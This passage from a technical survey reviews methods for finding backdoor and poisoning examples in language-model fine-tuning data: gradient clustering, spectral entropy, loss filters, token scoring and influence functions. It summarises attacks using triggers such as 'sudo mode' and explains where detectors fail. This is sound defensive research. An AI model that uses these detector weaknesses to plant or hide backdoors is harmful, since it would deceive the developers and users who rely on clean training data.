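3. Keep only the slowest waves, an eighth in each dimension, which leaves 1/64 of the numbers.
4. Use principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, to reduce these to 32 numbers per example.
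5. Sort the examples into two clusters according to the angles between their vectors, and discard the smaller cluster.

The transform is based on earlier findings that networks learn backdoors faster than ordinary behaviour, and that this difference appears in the slow waves. Slow waves have a clear meaning in images because neighbouring pixels are related, but neighbouring tokens in a vocabulary often aren't, so here the transform may simply compress the gradient. Wu and colleagues compared different layers and clustering algorithms but did not test GraCeFul without the transform. Three clustering algorithms stopped the backdoors equally well. Using gradients from the first attention layer failed, leaving attack success rates between 60% and 99%.

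Chen and colleagues, who developed the response-clustering method RFTC, used GraCeFul as a baseline and got much worse results with it than the original tests did. The table compares their results with the original ones, all for versions of Llama-2-7B. The false positive rates for the original tests are calculated from the reported scores.

| Tests | Data set | Rare words | Two ordinary words | Sentence trigger | False positives |
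|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | WebQA | 87.4% | 89.1% | 89.1% | 0% |
| Original | FreebaseQA | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Original | Natural Questions | 99.4% | 98.4% | 99.6% | 0% |
| Original | CoQA | 100% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 0% |
| RFTC baseline | IWSLT2017 sample | 49.3% | 34.0% | 97.6% | 2.3% to 4.0% |
| RFTC baseline | WMT18 sample | 83.8% | 100% | 99.0% | 4.3% |
| RFTC baseline | CoQA | 100% | 66.7% | 100% | 16.9% to 21.1% |

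"Sentence trigger" means a fixed inserted sentence in the original tests and a fixed sentence structure in the others.

Much of the spread probably comes from the number of planted outputs. In each original test, all the poison ended in the same words, but in the RFTC tests the rare-word and word-pair triggers each came with three planted sentences. GraCeFul always makes two clusters, so it can't separate three poisoned groups from each other and from the clean data. The detection rates of 34.0% and 66.7% are close to one third and two thirds, as if one or two of the three poisoned groups landed in the smaller cluster. GraCeFul caught at least 97.6% of the poison when the trigger was a sentence structure, which had only one planted sentence.

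The false positives on CoQA probably have a different cause. When Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran GraCeFul on unpoisoned data in *GradSentry*, it discarded 22% of the examples in CoQA and 48% in WebQA. The CoQA figure is close to the false positive rates of 17% to 21% that Chen and colleagues found with about 3% to 6% poison, so CoQA's gradients seem to have a natural division. In the original tests, 10% poison was apparently enough to determine the split. At lower shares, the clusters apparently followed the natural division, and the poison happened to fall mostly on the smaller side.

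Memory is also a problem. After the third step, each example is represented by about two million numbers. At four bytes per number, a batch of 50,000 examples would take roughly 400 gigabytes, even before the clustering compares every pair of examples. Chen and colleagues had to test GraCeFul on samples of 10,000 translations because the full sets did not fit in memory.

### GradSentry

GradSentry, from a group that shares two members with GraCeFul's, avoids clustering by giving each example a score of its own. It starts from the same output-layer gradient, keeps the first eighth of its rows and columns, and computes the 16 largest singular values $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_{16}$ of the resulting matrix. The singular values measure how strongly the gradient acts along each of its main directions. Spectral entropy measures how evenly that strength is spread:

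$$p_j = \frac{\sigma_j}{\sum_{l=1}^{k}\sigma_l}, \qquad \bar H = -\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} p_j \log p_j$$

Here $k$ is the number of singular values, and dividing by $\log k$ keeps the entropy between 0 and 1. For example, if a gradient has four singular values of 9, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the shares $p_j$ are 0.9, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, and the entropy is 0.31. If the values are 4, 3, 2 and 1, the shares are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.92. The entropy would be 1 if all four values were equal and 0 if only one were nonzero.

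Zhao and colleagues expect poisoned examples to score higher because each one has to teach the model both the normal task and the link between trigger and planted output. GradSentry fits a smooth curve to the distribution of scores and sets the threshold at the lowest point between the low-score and high-score peaks. If the curve does not have two clear peaks, it uses a threshold of 0.7.

They tested GradSentry on the same four question-answering sets, with 3,401 examples in WebQA and 5,000 in each of the others. The triggers were rare words, an inserted sentence about watching a film, ordinary words placed in two parts of the prompt, and a biblical writing style. With 10% poison, GradSentry caught every poisoned example in all 16 combinations of data set and trigger. The table gives GradSentry's false positive rates, calculated from the reported scores, and shows how much of each data set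 the three methods removed when there was no poison.

| Data set | GradSentry false positives | Removed from clean set: GradSentry | GraCeFul | CUBE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 8% to 10% | 10.6% | 47.5% | 20.6% |
| FreebaseQA | under 0.1% | 0.1% | 4.3% | 33.8% |
| CoQA | 0.1% | 0.1% | 22.4% | 43.2% |
| Natural Questions | 0.5% to 0.6% | 0.6% | 8.3% | 8.8% |

If 0.5% of the examples were poisoned and the error rates stayed the same, about 85% of the flagged examples in data like CoQA would be poisoned, but only about 5% in data like WebQA.

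GradSentry's average recall across data sets and triggers was also 100% at every poison share from 1% to 90%. The clustering methods did badly at shares of 50% and above. This is understandable for GraCeFul, which discards the smaller cluster, because that cluster is then the clean data. At shares of 5% or less, GradSentry's average scores imply that roughly 70% of the examples it flagged were poisoned. This average includes much weaker results on WebQA.

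The method takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example on a 7-billion-parameter model, or 17 to 42 minutes for a batch of 50,000. Longer prompts and responses would take more time. The poisoned examples also had higher entropy in six other models, but the best threshold ranged from about 0.70 to 0.80, so a buyer can't reuse one fixed value across models. Zhao and colleagues also report identical detection scores when they fine-tuned all of the model's weights instead of a small added set. The detector computes its scores before fine-tuning starts, so this result doesn't test it a second time.

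### Short answers with a fixed ending

Some triggers in these tests were natural language, including the sentence about a film, the ordinary words and the biblical style. The planted output varied much less. In all the experiments by Wu and colleagues and by Zhao and colleagues, a poisoned response was a correct answer followed by the same invitation to click a link. The correct answers averaged about five tokens, so the invitation made up most of a typical poisoned response.

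GradSentry may therefore have detected the length of the responses. For one example, the gradient of the output layer is

$$\nabla_W L = \sum_{t=1}^{T} (p_t - e_{y_t})\, h_t^{\top}$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens that the model is trained to produce, $h_t$ is the hidden vector at token $t$, $p_t$ is the model's predicted distribution and $e_{y_t}$ stands for the correct token. Each term of the sum is a matrix with only one nonzero singular value, so the gradient of a five-token answer has at most five of them. If the training loss covers only the response, as is usual in fine-tuning, the entropy of such an answer cannot exceed log 5 / log 16, or 0.58. On three of the four data sets, the best threshold was about 0.75, which an example can pass only if it has more than eight nonzero singular values. No answer with eight or fewer tokens could raise a false alarm, whatever its content, while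 the added invitation lifts a five-token answer well past eight.

Other results fit this explanation. Answers in WebQA, which had the most false positives, must list every correct answer, and some questions have many. In most of the middle-layer modules that Zhao and colleagues tried, the automatic threshold flagged almost the entire data set. Gradients in those layers also include contributions from the prompt's tokens, so even an example with a one-word answer can have many nonzero singular values.

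Zhao and colleagues tested an attack designed to lower the entropy by adding harmless text to the prompt and more of the correct answer to the response. GradSentry still caught every poisoned example, but the poisoned responses ended in the same invitation as before and were no shorter. A better control would add equally long harmless endings to clean answers, or use a planted behaviour that leaves the length unchanged.

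Length is less likely to fully explain GraCeFul's results, because GraCeFul compares gradient directions, and a shared ending would push many gradients in the same direction. But like RFTC, GraCeFul therefore depends on the repeated output. The gradients of vulnerable code or slanted answers may be no more similar to each other than those of clean examples on the same subject. None of these gradient tests included such poison.

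A buyer can easily check whether a score mostly measures length by comparing scores among responses with similar token counts. If the flagged examples no longer stand out, the detector probably flagged only the longest answers in the batch. If they still stand out, the buyer should look for a repeated phrase and confirm it by counting how often it appears.

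## Loss and speed of learning as signs of poison

A trial run also provides a simpler measurement than gradients or representations, namely how well the model predicts each response. The per-example loss averages this over the $T$ tokens of the response $y$, given the prompt $x$:

$$\ell = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

A token that the model gives a probability of 37% has a loss of 1, and one given a probability of 1 in 3,000 has a loss of 8. The average loss over a response's tokens is the logarithm of its perplexity, calculated given the prompt. It can therefore be high when the response doesn't fit the prompt, which the perplexity of the response alone would miss. Preference pairs use a different loss, which a later section covers.

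Poisoned examples can have a higher or lower loss than clean ones. The loss starts high if the model is unlikely to produce the poisoned response, such as the label "positive" for a hostile review. But a trigger that always appears with the same response makes that response easy to predict, and once the model has learned the link, the loss on poisoned examples can fall below that of clean ones.

### Fast learning in classifiers

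Li, Koren and colleagues (2021), in *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, poisoned 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and tracked the average loss during training. For every attack, the loss fell much faster on poisoned images than on clean ones in the first few epochs (passes through the data). For six of the attacks, the loss on poisoned images was almost zero after two epochs. It fell fastest for the strongest attacks, which makes sense because a few examples can install a backdoor only if the trigger is easy to learn.

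Removing the images with the lowest loss failed because some poisoned images keep a high loss even when the average for poisoned images is low, and 50 or 100 of them are enough for some attacks to work. By about epoch 20, many clean images have a low loss too. Li, Koren and colleagues therefore changed the training so that whenever an image's loss falls below 0.5, the next update raises it. This keeps the loss of clean images near 0.5, while the loss of poisoned images still falls below it because the network learns them so quickly. After 20 epochs, the method sets aside the 1% of images with the lowest loss and trains the network to unlearn them. Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 97.7% to 7.7%.

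This method is less useful to a buyer who wants a list of poisoned examples. If 10% of a batch is poisoned, the 1% set aside contains at most a tenth of the poisoned examples, which is enough for unlearning but leaves the rest unidentified. If 0.5% is poisoned, at least half of the examples set aside are clean. The method also sets aside 1% of a batch that contains no poison.

*SEEP* (2024) uses the same sign on text classifiers, but only as a starting point. Averaged over training, the probability of the given label was high for most poisoned film reviews, but this identified only some of them. SEEP therefore picks the 1% of examples that stand out most on a related measure of confidence, then searches for others with similar representations. Like clustering, this second step works only if the poisoned examples lie close together.

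### The first test on instruction tuning

A language model can already recognize a hostile review before fine-tuning, so it should give a false label a low probability from the start. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) therefore looked for poison among the examples with the highest loss.

They fine-tuned models on ten datasets of about 500 examples each, half about sentiment and half about toxicity. The trigger was an ordinary name, "James Bond". The poison was 100 dirty-label examples, about 2% of the data, in which a negative text containing the name was labeled positive. After ten epochs, a model with 3 billion parameters misclassified 92.8% of negative texts containing the name, averaged over 13 tasks that were not in the training data. Its accuracy on ordinary text did not drop.

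The filter removes the training examples with the highest loss under a model of the same kind, trained on the poisoned data for only two epochs. Removing the top 6.3% of the data removed half of the poison. Retraining on the remainder reduced misclassification to 35.2% but lowered accuracy by 3.0%.

In a set of about 5,000 examples, the filter flags about 315, of which 50 are poisoned. Its detection rate is 50%, its false positive rate is 5.4% and its precision is 16%. If 0.5% of the examples were poisoned, the same error rates would give a precision of 4.4%.

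Wan and colleagues repeated the filter with other checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and found that the result depends heavily on when the loss is measured. The precision figures are calculated for 5,000 examples.

| Epochs before measuring loss | Data removed to catch half the poison | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22.4% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 6.3% | 16% |
| 6 | 53.2% | 1.9% |

Removing half the data at random would catch half the poison, so after six epochs the filter was slightly worse than chance. After two epochs, the model had learned most of the ordinary task, with accuracy 4.5% below its final level, but the trigger worked in only 21.4% of tests. Most of the backdoor formed between the third and sixth epochs. The filter works after the model has learned most of the task but before it has learned the trigger. A buyer can track the accuracy but not the backdoor, and so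 cannot tell when this period ends. It may end sooner in larger models, since the 11-billion-parameter model needed fewer epochs to reach the same misclassification rate.

Wan and colleagues concluded that poison takes longer to learn than clean data, the opposite of what Li, Koren and colleagues saw in images. The difference is probably due in large part to how much the models had learned before training on the poisoned data. An untrained image classifier has to learn everything, and the trigger is the easiest thing to learn. A pretrained language model can already do much of the clean task, but to learn the poison it has to override its earlier training. The poisoned share of the data was also about five times as large in the image sets, and the loss on poisoned images fell faster as that share rose.

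### Newer models and the opposite sign

Two more recent tests of the same filter show that high loss is not a dependable sign of poison in language models either. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* measured loss after two epochs, as Wan and colleagues had, in models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. The poison had lower loss than the clean data. Ranking by high loss gave an AUROC of 0.029 for multiple-choice questions, 0.000 for tweets and 0.000 for open-ended questions. In the last two tasks, practically every poisoned example had a lower loss than every clean one, so a buyer using the original filter would have discarded clean data and kept the poison. Ranking by low loss instead would have separated the two almost perfectly.

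The planted outputs may explain the reversal. Tweets about AI were always labelled "negative", the answer to questions with unusually formatted options was always A, and harmless questions about self-harm or drug use were always refused. Once a model has learned such a rule, it can predict the planted output with near certainty, while the clean answers still vary. The poison shares were also mostly higher than in the first test, at 2% to 10%, and the models may have learned the backdoors within the two epochs.

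*Poison Once, Refuse Forever* (2025) trained Llama-7B for six epochs on 10,000 examples, 1% of which taught the model to refuse requests on a chosen topic. Removing the half of the data with the highest loss removed 48% of the poison, so neither high nor low loss was a useful sign of a poisoned example. The paper suggests that the model already knew how to refuse, which made the poisoned responses easy to learn. But in the experiment by Wan and colleagues, filtering by loss was also no better than chance after six epochs, so measuring the loss earlier might have given a different result.

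Low loss is most likely when the planted response is the same every time. *TokenSwap* (2025) swapped two words in each poisoned answer, such as the subject and object, to plant a subtler behaviour in models that describe images. The swapped words differed from example to example, and during training the models' confidence in them stayed lower than their confidence in a fixed planted output. With this kind of poison, the affected tokens may keep a high loss long after a fixed sentence would have become predictable. Vulnerable code that varies between examples might do the same, unless the model already writes such code.

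The direction of the effect therefore varies across models and attacks, and these tests covered only models of up to 7 billion parameters. A buyer should record the loss before the trial run and at several points during it, then read examples from both ends of the loss ranking. This takes more work than applying a single filter, since taking 1% from each end at three checkpoints could flag up to 6% of the batch, or 3,000 of 50,000 examples. The high-loss end will contain typing errors, rare names and facts the model does not yet know, and those facts may be what the buyer is paying for. The low-loss end will contain standard refusals, one-word labels and the fixed formats that the labelling instructions require.

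The rest of the data also affects what the model learns from poisoned examples. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a small set of poisoned examples could fail to install a backdoor on its own but install it reliably when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The clean examples teach the model to link the planted behaviour to the trigger rather than to the task in general. A buyer who runs the trial on a handful of suspicious examples, or on a batch split by task, could therefore miss a backdoor that the full batch would produce.

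*Learning and Forgetting Unsafe Examples in Large Language Models* (2023) introduces ForgetFilter, which trains the model on the suspect data, then on safe examples, and removes the suspect examples that the model forgets most. This could help when the planted behaviour conflicts with the safety data. It is less promising when the planted behaviour is refusing requests on a harmless topic, because ordinary safety data also teaches the model to refuse.

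### Poison with correct labels

Loss is a much weaker sign of clean-label poison, whose labels are correct. Wan and colleagues also planted 100 correctly labeled positive texts about James Bond. The trained model then misclassified 55.6% of negative texts containing the name. The rate rose to 71.6% with 200 planted examples and 77.6% with 400.

The text of a clean-label example agrees with its label, so a model that can judge sentiment should predict the label fairly well. The attacker plants a pattern by repeatedly pairing the name with positive texts, and the loss on a single example doesn't measure that repetition. Wan and colleagues selected positive texts that another model tended to misread as negative, so some of their clean-label examples probably had a higher loss. But an honest dataset also contains lukewarm reviews, and a high-loss filter cannot distinguish those from texts an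 attacker chose. Wan and colleagues reported the filter's results only for dirty-label poison.

Clean-label attacks need more poisoned examples than dirty-label attacks, which can help the buyer detect them. In *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (2024), they needed at least 25 times as many as dirty-label attacks that worked as well or better. Even if the loss of each example is normal, a group that large is easier to find by comparing examples, for instance with the z-score test for words associated with one label.

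### A few bad tokens in a long response

Averaging hides a short insertion. Suppose a response has 200 tokens, five of which an attacker inserted. If each inserted token has a loss of 8 and the other 195 have a loss of 1, the mean is

$$\frac{5\cdot 8 + 195\cdot 1}{200} = 1.175$$

Many honest responses will have a higher mean than that. In a 20-token response, the same insertion would raise the mean to 2.75. The example also makes detection look easier than it usually is, because the later words of an ordinary phrase are usually easy to predict from the first. If only one token had a loss of 8, the mean of the long response would be 1.035.

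Measuring how fast the loss falls does not solve the problem. If training reduces the loss of the five inserted tokens to zero and leaves the others unchanged, the inserted tokens go from very improbable to certain, but the mean loss for the whole response falls only from 1.175 to 0.975.

Long responses can weaken the attack too. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 models with 2 to 32 billion parameters on 1,000 clean examples and 10 poisoned ones. The poisoned examples taught the models to mention a particular name, place, animal or year when writing poems. With one mention per poisoned response, the average success rate was 33.7% for responses of 100 words, 26.0% for 500 words and 11.4% for 1,000 words. Length is only a partial protection, because when the mention came in the first fifth of a 1,000-word response, success rose from 13.2% to 45.6% for a year and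 from 15.4% to 55.6% for a place.

A buyer can avoid the averaging by scoring short stretches of text and giving each response the score of its worst stretch. In the 200-token example, a five-token window that covers the insertion has a mean loss of 8. If the buyer cuts the response into fixed blocks of five tokens, a boundary may split the insertion, but one of the two blocks will still average at least 5.2. Sentence scores are easier to review but less sensitive. If the five tokens are part of a 25-token sentence, the sentence's mean loss is only 2.4.

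Long clean responses then raise more false alarms than short ones, as with RFTC's worst-sentence score. A 200-token response has 40 blocks of five tokens. If each clean block has a 0.1% chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, 3.9% of clean responses are flagged, or about 1,950 in a batch of 50,000 with 250 poisoned examples. The buyer should therefore set the threshold on whole responses and compare responses of similar length. Names, numbers and quotations will still cause many of the alarms.

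*DataShield* (2026) splits each response at line breaks, spaces and punctuation before converting the text to tokens, so that models with different vocabularies score the same pieces. A buyer could measure loss on these pieces, although *DataShield*'s own score is not a loss. Training then ignores the flagged pieces and keeps the rest of the response.

Comparing two models can remove some of the false alarms caused by rare words. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning*, trained one model on harmful examples and another on good examples of the intended task, then scored each token by the difference in loss:

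$$s_t = \ell_t^{\text{task}} - \ell_t^{\text{harmful}}$$

An unusual surname might have a loss of 7 in both models and score 0. A token with a loss of 6 in the task model and 1 in the harmful one scores 5, which suggests it belongs to the harmful behaviour. The method excludes the highest-scoring tokens from training.

Li, Liu and colleagues found that the shift towards unsafe behaviour was strongest in the first few tokens of a response, where a model begins to refuse or comply. But excluding the first five tokens of every response made the model less useful, and some later tokens also contributed to the shift. The two-model score handles both problems, but it needs harmful examples to train on, which a buyer can supply only after deciding which behaviour to look for.

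## Tracing a known bad behaviour to its training examples

Suppose a trial model answers a question about savings accounts by recommending a bank nobody mentioned. The buyer can use that prompt and response as a query to look for the training examples that caused the behaviour. The direct method is to retrain the model without each example in turn, which would take 50,000 training runs for a batch of 50,000 examples. Influence functions, which statisticians have used since the 1970s, use a single trained model to estimate how removing each example would change the response.

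### How influence functions work

An influence function estimates how the loss on the query would change if one training example counted slightly more. Training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss over the batch. Giving an example $z$ a little more weight moves that minimum, and the move changes the loss on the query $q$:

$$I(q, z) = -\nabla_\theta L(q)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta L(z)$$

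- $\nabla_\theta L(q)$ is the query gradient, which lists how the loss on the query changes with each parameter.
- $\nabla_\theta L(z)$ is the same list for the training example. It gives the direction in which the example pushes the parameters.
- $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. It measures how sharply the loss curves in each direction, and so how firmly the rest of the data holds the parameters in place. Its inverse turns the example's push into an actual movement.

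A negative value means that more weight on the example would lower the loss on the query and make the unwanted response more likely. The most suspicious examples therefore have the most negative values.

Suppose a model has two parameters and the query gradient is (1, 1). A poisoned example has the gradient (2, 0) and a clean one has (0, 3). The dot product with the query gradient is 1·2 + 1·0 = 2 for the poisoned example and 3 for the clean one, so the clean example ranks first. Now suppose the Hessian has 1 and 4 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The loss curves four times as sharply along the second parameter, so the clean example moves that parameter only a quarter as far. The influence is −2 for the poisoned example and −0.75 for the clean one, so the poisoned example now ranks first.

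### Approximations and their cost

The Hessian has a row and a column for every trained parameter. Developers often fine-tune with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. In one modest setup, this leaves Llama-2-7B with about 2 million trained parameters, but the Hessian would still have 4.4 trillion entries and fill about 18 terabytes. Researchers therefore approximate it:

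- **LiSSA** never builds the inverse. It refines an estimate of the inverse Hessian times a gradient over several steps, commonly ten.
- **DataInf** inverts a simple matrix for each example and averages the inverses, instead of averaging first and inverting the result. The order matters, since the inverse of the average of 1 and 3 is 0.5, while the average of their inverses is 0.67.
- **EK-FAC**, which Grosse and colleagues adapted to language models in 2023, treats each layer separately and assumes that a layer's activations and gradients are independent. The layer's huge matrix then splits into two small ones that are easy to invert.

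A cheaper option is to drop the Hessian and rank examples by plain gradient products.

*IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) reports that scoring a billion tokens with EK-FAC on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model takes 145 hours on one H100 GPU. At that rate, 50,000 examples of 500 tokens each would take under four hours. For models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) reports 1,161 seconds to score 1,000 examples, or about 16 hours for 50,000, not counting the time to prepare the inverse Hessian. This is practical for a buyer with a few queries, so the main doubt is whether the rankings are right.

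### A test on backdoors

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter models to comply with harmful requests that ended in a trigger, such as "sudo mode" or "do anything now", and to refuse the same requests without it. Each query was a new request with a trigger. A tracing method was counted as correct if the training example it ranked first had the same trigger.

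They compared influence functions with representation similarity, which ranks training examples by how closely their representations match the query's. Representation similarity uses only the final layer's vector for the last token and needs no gradients. The table gives the hit rates for one, three and five triggers. The last row is calculated from the number of equal-sized groups in the data, including the group without a trigger.

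| Method | Llama-2: 1 trigger | 3 | 5 | Mistral: 1 trigger | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient products | 72% | 33% | 43% | 82% | 39% | 20% |
| LiSSA | 72% | 37% | 43% | 82% | 39% | 20% |
| DataInf | 73% | 52% | 26% | 79% | 31% | 16% |
| Representation similarity | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| Random choice | 50% | 25% | 17% | 50% | 25% | 17% |

With five triggers, influence functions did little better than chance on Mistral. The scoring counted a poisoned example as a miss if it had a different trigger, which is stricter than a buyer needs. But at least half of the training data was poisoned in every run, which makes a hit far easier than in a batch with 0.5% poison.

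The test also suited representation similarity. Each trigger was a fixed phrase at the end of the prompt, and most had their own opening words in the response, such as "Sure daddy!". Counting words would have found these examples without a query. A topic trigger, such as a company, would be harder to trace, because a batch may contain both honest and poisoned answers about that company, and similarity could rank both highly. An influence function can in principle separate them, since training on an honest answer to a similar question should raise the loss on the slanted response.

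In another test, Li, Zhao and colleagues mixed 20 harmful examples into a set of harmless ones, so that they made up 8% of the data. Representation similarity ranked a harmful example first for at least 96% of queries, while influence functions did so for at most 7% with Llama-2 and 21% with Mistral. However, the top 20 examples ranked by similarity included only 51% of the harmful ones with Llama-2 and 16% with Mistral. A buyer could therefore expect similarity to find a first poisoned example, but not the whole set.

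### Why the rankings failed

Li, Zhao and colleagues name three causes, one of which is the approximation of the Hessian. The exact inverse may not exist, so the methods add a small number λ, called damping, to every entry on the diagonal. When the Hessian contains little information compared with its size, as they expect with LoRA, the damped inverse is close to a constant times the identity matrix, and the correction almost disappears. In the two-parameter example, the poisoned example's influence has size 2/(1+λ) and the clean one's has size 3/(4+λ), so the clean example ranks first again once λ exceeds 5. This would explain why LiSSA's results barely differ from those of plain gradient products.

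Another cause is that the formula assumes training has reached a minimum, but fine-tuning usually stops near one. The accuracy of the influence scores rose and fell between checkpoints, while representation similarity stayed accurate.

The third cause is that the influence formula tracks changes in parameters, which may not match changes in behaviour. Fine-tuning on harmless data and on harmful data moved Llama-2's parameters the same distance, 0.13, but the rate of compliance with harmful requests changed by 0.24 percentage points with the harmless data and 91 with the harmful data. This evidence is weaker than it looks because distance ignores direction, which the formula takes into account by multiplying the parameter movement by the query gradient.

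In *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) had already found a further cause in smaller models, which they call the low-loss penalty. As a model learns an example, the example's loss and gradient shrink towards zero, and so does its influence score. Poison with a consistent trigger is often easy to learn, so a successful attack can cause influence functions to overlook it. If the poisoned example's gradient in the two-parameter model shrinks from (2, 0) to (0.02, 0), its influence falls to 0.02 in size, far below the clean example's 0.75.

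Their remedy is to divide each gradient by its length, so that only its direction counts. The poisoned gradient becomes (1, 0) and the clean one (0, 1), and their influences have sizes 1 and 0.25. The version they recommend, GAS (gradient aggregated similarity), leaves out the Hessian and adds up the agreement between the two directions over several checkpoints $t$:

$$\text{GAS}(z, q) = \sum_t \frac{\eta_t}{b}\cdot \frac{\nabla L_t(z)\cdot \nabla L_t(q)}{\|\nabla L_t(z)\|\,\|\nabla L_t(q)\|}$$

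Here $\eta_t$ is the learning rate at that checkpoint and $b$ is the number of examples in each training update. Using several checkpoints helps because even an easily learned example had a large gradient at some point.

Hammoudeh and Lowd tested GAS on a 125-million-parameter classifier trained on 67,349 clean film reviews and 50 poisoned ones (0.07% of the data). The poison made the model misjudge texts containing a chosen phrase. Starting from one misjudged text, they removed the most influential reviews and retrained until the model judged the text correctly. This removed 99.6% of the poison and 0.02% of the clean reviews, so about 79% of the removed reviews were poisoned. Few published detectors have reached that precision with so small a share of poison. However, the classifier had only two labels, and the researchers knew which text to start from.

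### Newer results on language models

Later work suggests that influence scores carry real information about fine-tuning data. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. About 45% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were then harmful. They then removed a fifth of the data and retrained, repeating each experiment 12 times with different random seeds and orderings. Removing a random fifth barely changed the rate of harmful answers, removing the most influential fifth lowered it to about 40%, and removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%.

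EK-FAC did only slightly better than the cosine between gradients, which ignores gradient length, as GAS does, but uses only the last checkpoint. The Hessian may therefore matter less than removing the low-loss penalty. Paulo and colleagues also used a much richer query than a single response, combining ten answers to each of 44 questions. They gave harmful and harmless answers opposite signs, which should cancel whatever the answers share, such as being in English.

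However, WildGuard, a classifier for harmful text, recognised bad advice better than influence scores did. When half of the examples were good advice, WildGuard separated the two halves with an AUROC of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for EK-FAC. If a reader can recognise the poison, reading the examples takes less computation and is more accurate. Influence scores also transferred poorly between models. On two of the three data sets, some pairs of models gave rankings that disagreed more often than they agreed, while rankings from two runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85. A buyer should therefore compute influence on the model it intends to train, or on a closely related one. Coalson and colleagues did get useful scores from a model up to 7.5 times smaller than the target, which reduced the computation considerably.

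Tracing generally seems to work better when it contrasts unwanted behaviour with ordinary behaviour. To trace toxic language, Coalson and colleagues first averaged the gradients of many toxic queries. Removing the most influential 10% of the training data reduced toxicity by at most 10%, and removing half reduced it by a third but made the model much less fluent. Many documents ranked high because of punctuation and words such as "the". Subtracting the gradient of non-toxic queries and scoring single tokens gave better targets. A buyer can create a similar contrast by pairing the query with a normal answer to the same prompt.

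Any ranking also needs a control. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (Nautiyal, 2026) trained a model to answer a trigger with a nonsense word, using reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own answers instead of showing it examples. Ranking the training steps by gradient size, without a query, found the responsible steps at 4.2 to 4.5 times the chance rate. In two of three runs, this matched or beat the best method that used a query. In supervised fine-tuning, a buyer can rank the batch by gradient size and again with an unrelated query as controls. Examples that rank near the top every time have little to do with the behaviour being traced.

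At the largest scales, developers may skip influence calculations altogether. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) treats the inverse Hessian as intractable and instead retrieves training text with similar representations, which it describes as a proxy for influence and not a causal account. An ordinary text search is simpler still, and Kowal and colleagues cite earlier work in which a word-matching search rivalled influence methods at finding the source of a fact.

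### Starting from one bad output

All of these methods need a query that shows the behaviour. It might come from a user's complaint, from safety testing or from an auditing agent that questioned the trial model. If the trigger is a secret phrase, the model behaves normally in the buyer's tests, so the buyer has no query to trace from.

The query should also come from one of the model's real responses. In Nautiyal's experiments, the gradient of the planted word had a cosine of 0.11 to 0.30 with a query taken from the model's own answers, but −0.11 to 0 with a query made from an artificial answer that began with the word. A buyer who guesses at a planted behaviour and writes an example by hand could therefore search in the wrong direction.

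*Δ-Influence* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) needs only one affected input. The method computes the influence of every training image on one misclassified image, then gives the misclassified image a random label, blurs or rotates it, and computes the influence again. The change breaks the link between the trigger and the planted label, so the influence of poisoned images drops sharply. The influence of a clean image may drop after some changes but seldom after all of them, so the method repeats the test with different changes and flags a training image if its influence drops by more than a threshold nearly every time.

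They tested it on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which is the same size but has more classes, and poisoned 0.25% to 1% of the images. The attacks were a faint pattern across the whole image, a clean-label attack and a small patch. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

| Data set and attack | EK-FAC: detection | Precision | Δ-Influence: detection | Precision | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
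| CIFAR-10, faint pattern | 100% | 2.9% | 100% | 13.3% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, clean-label | 17.4% | 0.8% | 19.4% | 3.3% | 5.7% |
| CIFAR-10, patch | 67.1% | 2.8% | 99.1% | 17.6% | 4.7% |
| CIFAR-100, faint pattern | 96.8% | 0.9% | 100% | 2.9% | 8.4% |
| CIFAR-100, clean-label | 47.2% | 0.4% | 62.4% | 2.1% | 7.3% |
| CIFAR-100, patch | 70.0% | 3.2% | 96.9% | 37.3% | 1.1% |

Removing the flagged images and retraining brought the success rate of all six attacks below 5%. This stopped the clean-label attack on CIFAR-10 even though the method had found only a fifth of its poisoned images. Removing the other four fifths instead left the attack fully effective, so the flagged fifth alone accounted for its effect.

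Precision is still low for a buyer who wants to show a vendor which examples were poisoned. Querying with more affected images helps. On a set of larger photographs with 10% poison, precision against the patch rose from 49% with one affected image to 67% with five, but ten were no better.

When a buyer has found one poisoned example by reading, using that example as the query is unreliable. In the clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, this approach found only 8.4% of the poison and the attack still worked every time, although the approach succeeded on CIFAR-100. Li, Li and colleagues argue that poisoned examples influence the planted behaviour more strongly than they influence one another. It is therefore better to use the known example to provoke the behaviour in the trial model and trace the resulting output.

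The tests covered only images. For text, a buyer could replace the planted response with an ordinary one and paraphrase the prompt, but paraphrasing may not remove a trigger that depends on the prompt's topic.

### Searching for the query

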